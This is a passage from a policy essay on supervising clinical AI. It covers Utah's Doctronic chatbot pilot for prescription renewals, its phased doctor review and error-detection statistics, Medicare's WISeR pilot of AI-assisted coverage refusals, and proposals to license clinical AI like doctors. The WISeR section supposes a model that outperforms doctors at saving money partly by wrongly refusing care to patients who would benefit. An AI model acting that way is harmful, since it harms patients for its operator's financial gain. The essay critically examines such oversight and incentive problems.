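When nobody has trained a separate program to divide the cases, a language model has to identify the ones it can't handle. In the opinion essay *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) compare the supervising doctor to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office. They think AI is much worse at expressing uncertainty than at solving hard cases. Handing over a case is also risky, because a summary that leaves out one symptom can mislead the doctor. They call for trials of how AI should pass patients to doctors.

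### Prescription renewals in Utah

The problem of handing over matters most when software acts alone. Letting it do so is easiest to defend for a single narrow task. Pozzi and colleagues give examining eye photographs for diabetic damage as an exceptional case where a model's output can stand by itself, but Utah is trying something harder than this.

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask a chatbot made by Doctronic to renew a prescription. A patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either renews the drug or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled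 substance.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three planned phases for the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon afterwards, and in the third they check a random sample. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so doctors had still been making the decisions on the software's recommendations.

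The results of the first five months look good at first sight. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

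The 97% agreement figure is too generous, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and approval by either counted as agreement. If an unsafe renewal has a 50% chance of getting past any one doctor, it has a 75% chance of getting past at least one of two. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and relied on information collected by its chatbot. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new illness, the doctors could agree with it and still be wrong. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah, offers a fairer comparison by reporting that doctors agreed with the software about as often as with each other. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

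The two possible errors are renewing a drug that has become dangerous and leaving a patient without a drug he needs. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told Perrone that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. For example, someone taking blood thinners may have developed an ulcer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what the pharmacy database can't show, including recent blood tests, a new pregnancy, and a doctor's decision to stop the drug. The office concedes that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

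But the same office points out that, without Doctronic, busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. It also cites an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medication as prescribed. Nobody has yet shown that Doctronic reduces that number, and many of the people who died had a prescription but didn't take the pills.

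The state has narrowed the task in response to such worries. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For blood thinners, it wanted the chatbot to ask about bruising, bleeding and planned operations, and to send the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. These patients would also need up-to-date lab results and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. These rules reduce dangerous renewals but make the service less convenient for people who find it hard to see a doctor.

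Doctronic's software already errs on the side of caution. In the first five months it sent 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of those referrals were unnecessary, which is about 9 in every 100 requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce unnecessary referrals but probably increase unsafe renewals. Because the company charges for renewals, it shouldn't set the approval threshold by itself.

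The trial period may also be too short. According to Nonalgorithmic, doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Suppose the software makes a serious mistake in one request in 500. Even if doctors notice every mistake, there is a 61% chance that they will find none in the first 250. They would expect to find two in the next 1,000, but only after those prescriptions had gone out. Progress has been slow, too. By the end of September the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests.

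In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that they had heard of it only after the agreement. Officials refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. That seems a reasonable condition for the third phase, but a lack of evidence would be a poor reason to stop the first phase, which is how the state could get it.

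### When software helps to refuse care

Doctronic's software can approve a request but must pass a doubtful one to a doctor. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, has a pilot in which doubtful requests end in refusal. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

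Technology companies use AI to review requests for Medicare to pay for certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. If a company finds that a treatment doesn't meet Medicare's rules, Medicare won't pay for it, but the treating doctor can resubmit the request or appeal. Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make every decision to refuse, so formally one clinician is overriding another with a model's help. But the company receives a share of the money its refusals save, and a reviewer who works for it and has little time per case may approve the software's recommendation without judging the case independently.

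The argument for deferring to a better model is about harm to patients, so it doesn't support this arrangement as it stands. Suppose doctors request a $5,000 treatment for 1,000 patients, of whom 700 would benefit. The reviewers refuse 300 requests, 240 for patients who wouldn't have benefited and 60 for patients who would. Medicare saves $1.5 million, including $300,000 from the 60 mistaken refusals. If the company learned to avoid those mistakes, Medicare's savings would fall. So a model could beat doctors at reducing spending partly by making errors that hurt patients.

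Matching Medicare's rules more accurately than doctors do wouldn't be enough either, unless following those rules makes patients healthier. It may well do so in some cases. In trials, keyhole surgery did little for most arthritic knees, and a patient who avoids a useless operation also avoids its risks. Medicare could find out by comparing the health of patients in the six states, including those who gave up after a refusal, with that of similar patients elsewhere. If patients in the six states were in slightly worse health, Medicare could still argue that the money does more good for other people. But it would have to defend that trade-off openly, as Mainz and colleagues do for cheaper models, and couldn't rely on the claim that the model's decisions are best for each patient.

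### Licensing a model like a doctor

Utah had to waive its own rules to let Doctronic operate. A more permanent solution would be to license clinical AI much as states license doctors. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) discusses this idea, and Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel make a detailed proposal in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (*JAMA*, 2026). Wachter and Emanuel agree on licensing even though they disagree about how much patients still need doctors.

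Bergman explained the plan to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases, as they do for newly qualified doctors. If it did well, it would get a licence for particular tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for instance, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would have to refer anything outside the licence's scope to a human. The licence would last a year or two.

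A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would issue the licences, and states would have to accept its decisions about competence. Bergman would leave states to regulate matters such as supervision and insurance coverage, and approves of California's ban on using AI to deny coverage. Clinics and hospitals would have to test the system on their own patients, which Bergman calls the lesson of Epic's sepsis model.

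The exam is the weakest part of the plan. Current models already do very well on such tests, and in the NOHARM study, test scores only moderately predicted which models gave safer advice. The supervised period is much more informative if it includes enough patients to reveal rare but serious mistakes. As the Utah figures show, that could take thousands of cases for each task. Limiting the scope of the licence helps because a clinic can collect thousands of similar cases much faster than it can test everything a general practitioner does.

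The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would leave licensing to the states and classify AI systems by role, either informational or autonomous, and by how dangerous the condition is. It also aims to stop regulators from protecting human clinicians' incomes. This concern is fair, since doctors have a financial interest in keeping AI out. But companies also stand to profit from its adoption, and a state competing to attract them might set a lower standard than a federal office would.

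Neither plan specifies what happens when a licensed system and a doctor disagree about a patient. Bergman's rural clinic may have no doctor. If it later hired one, its managers would have to decide whether she could cancel the system's referrals, whether she had to explain why, and whom to call if neither she nor the patient was convinced.
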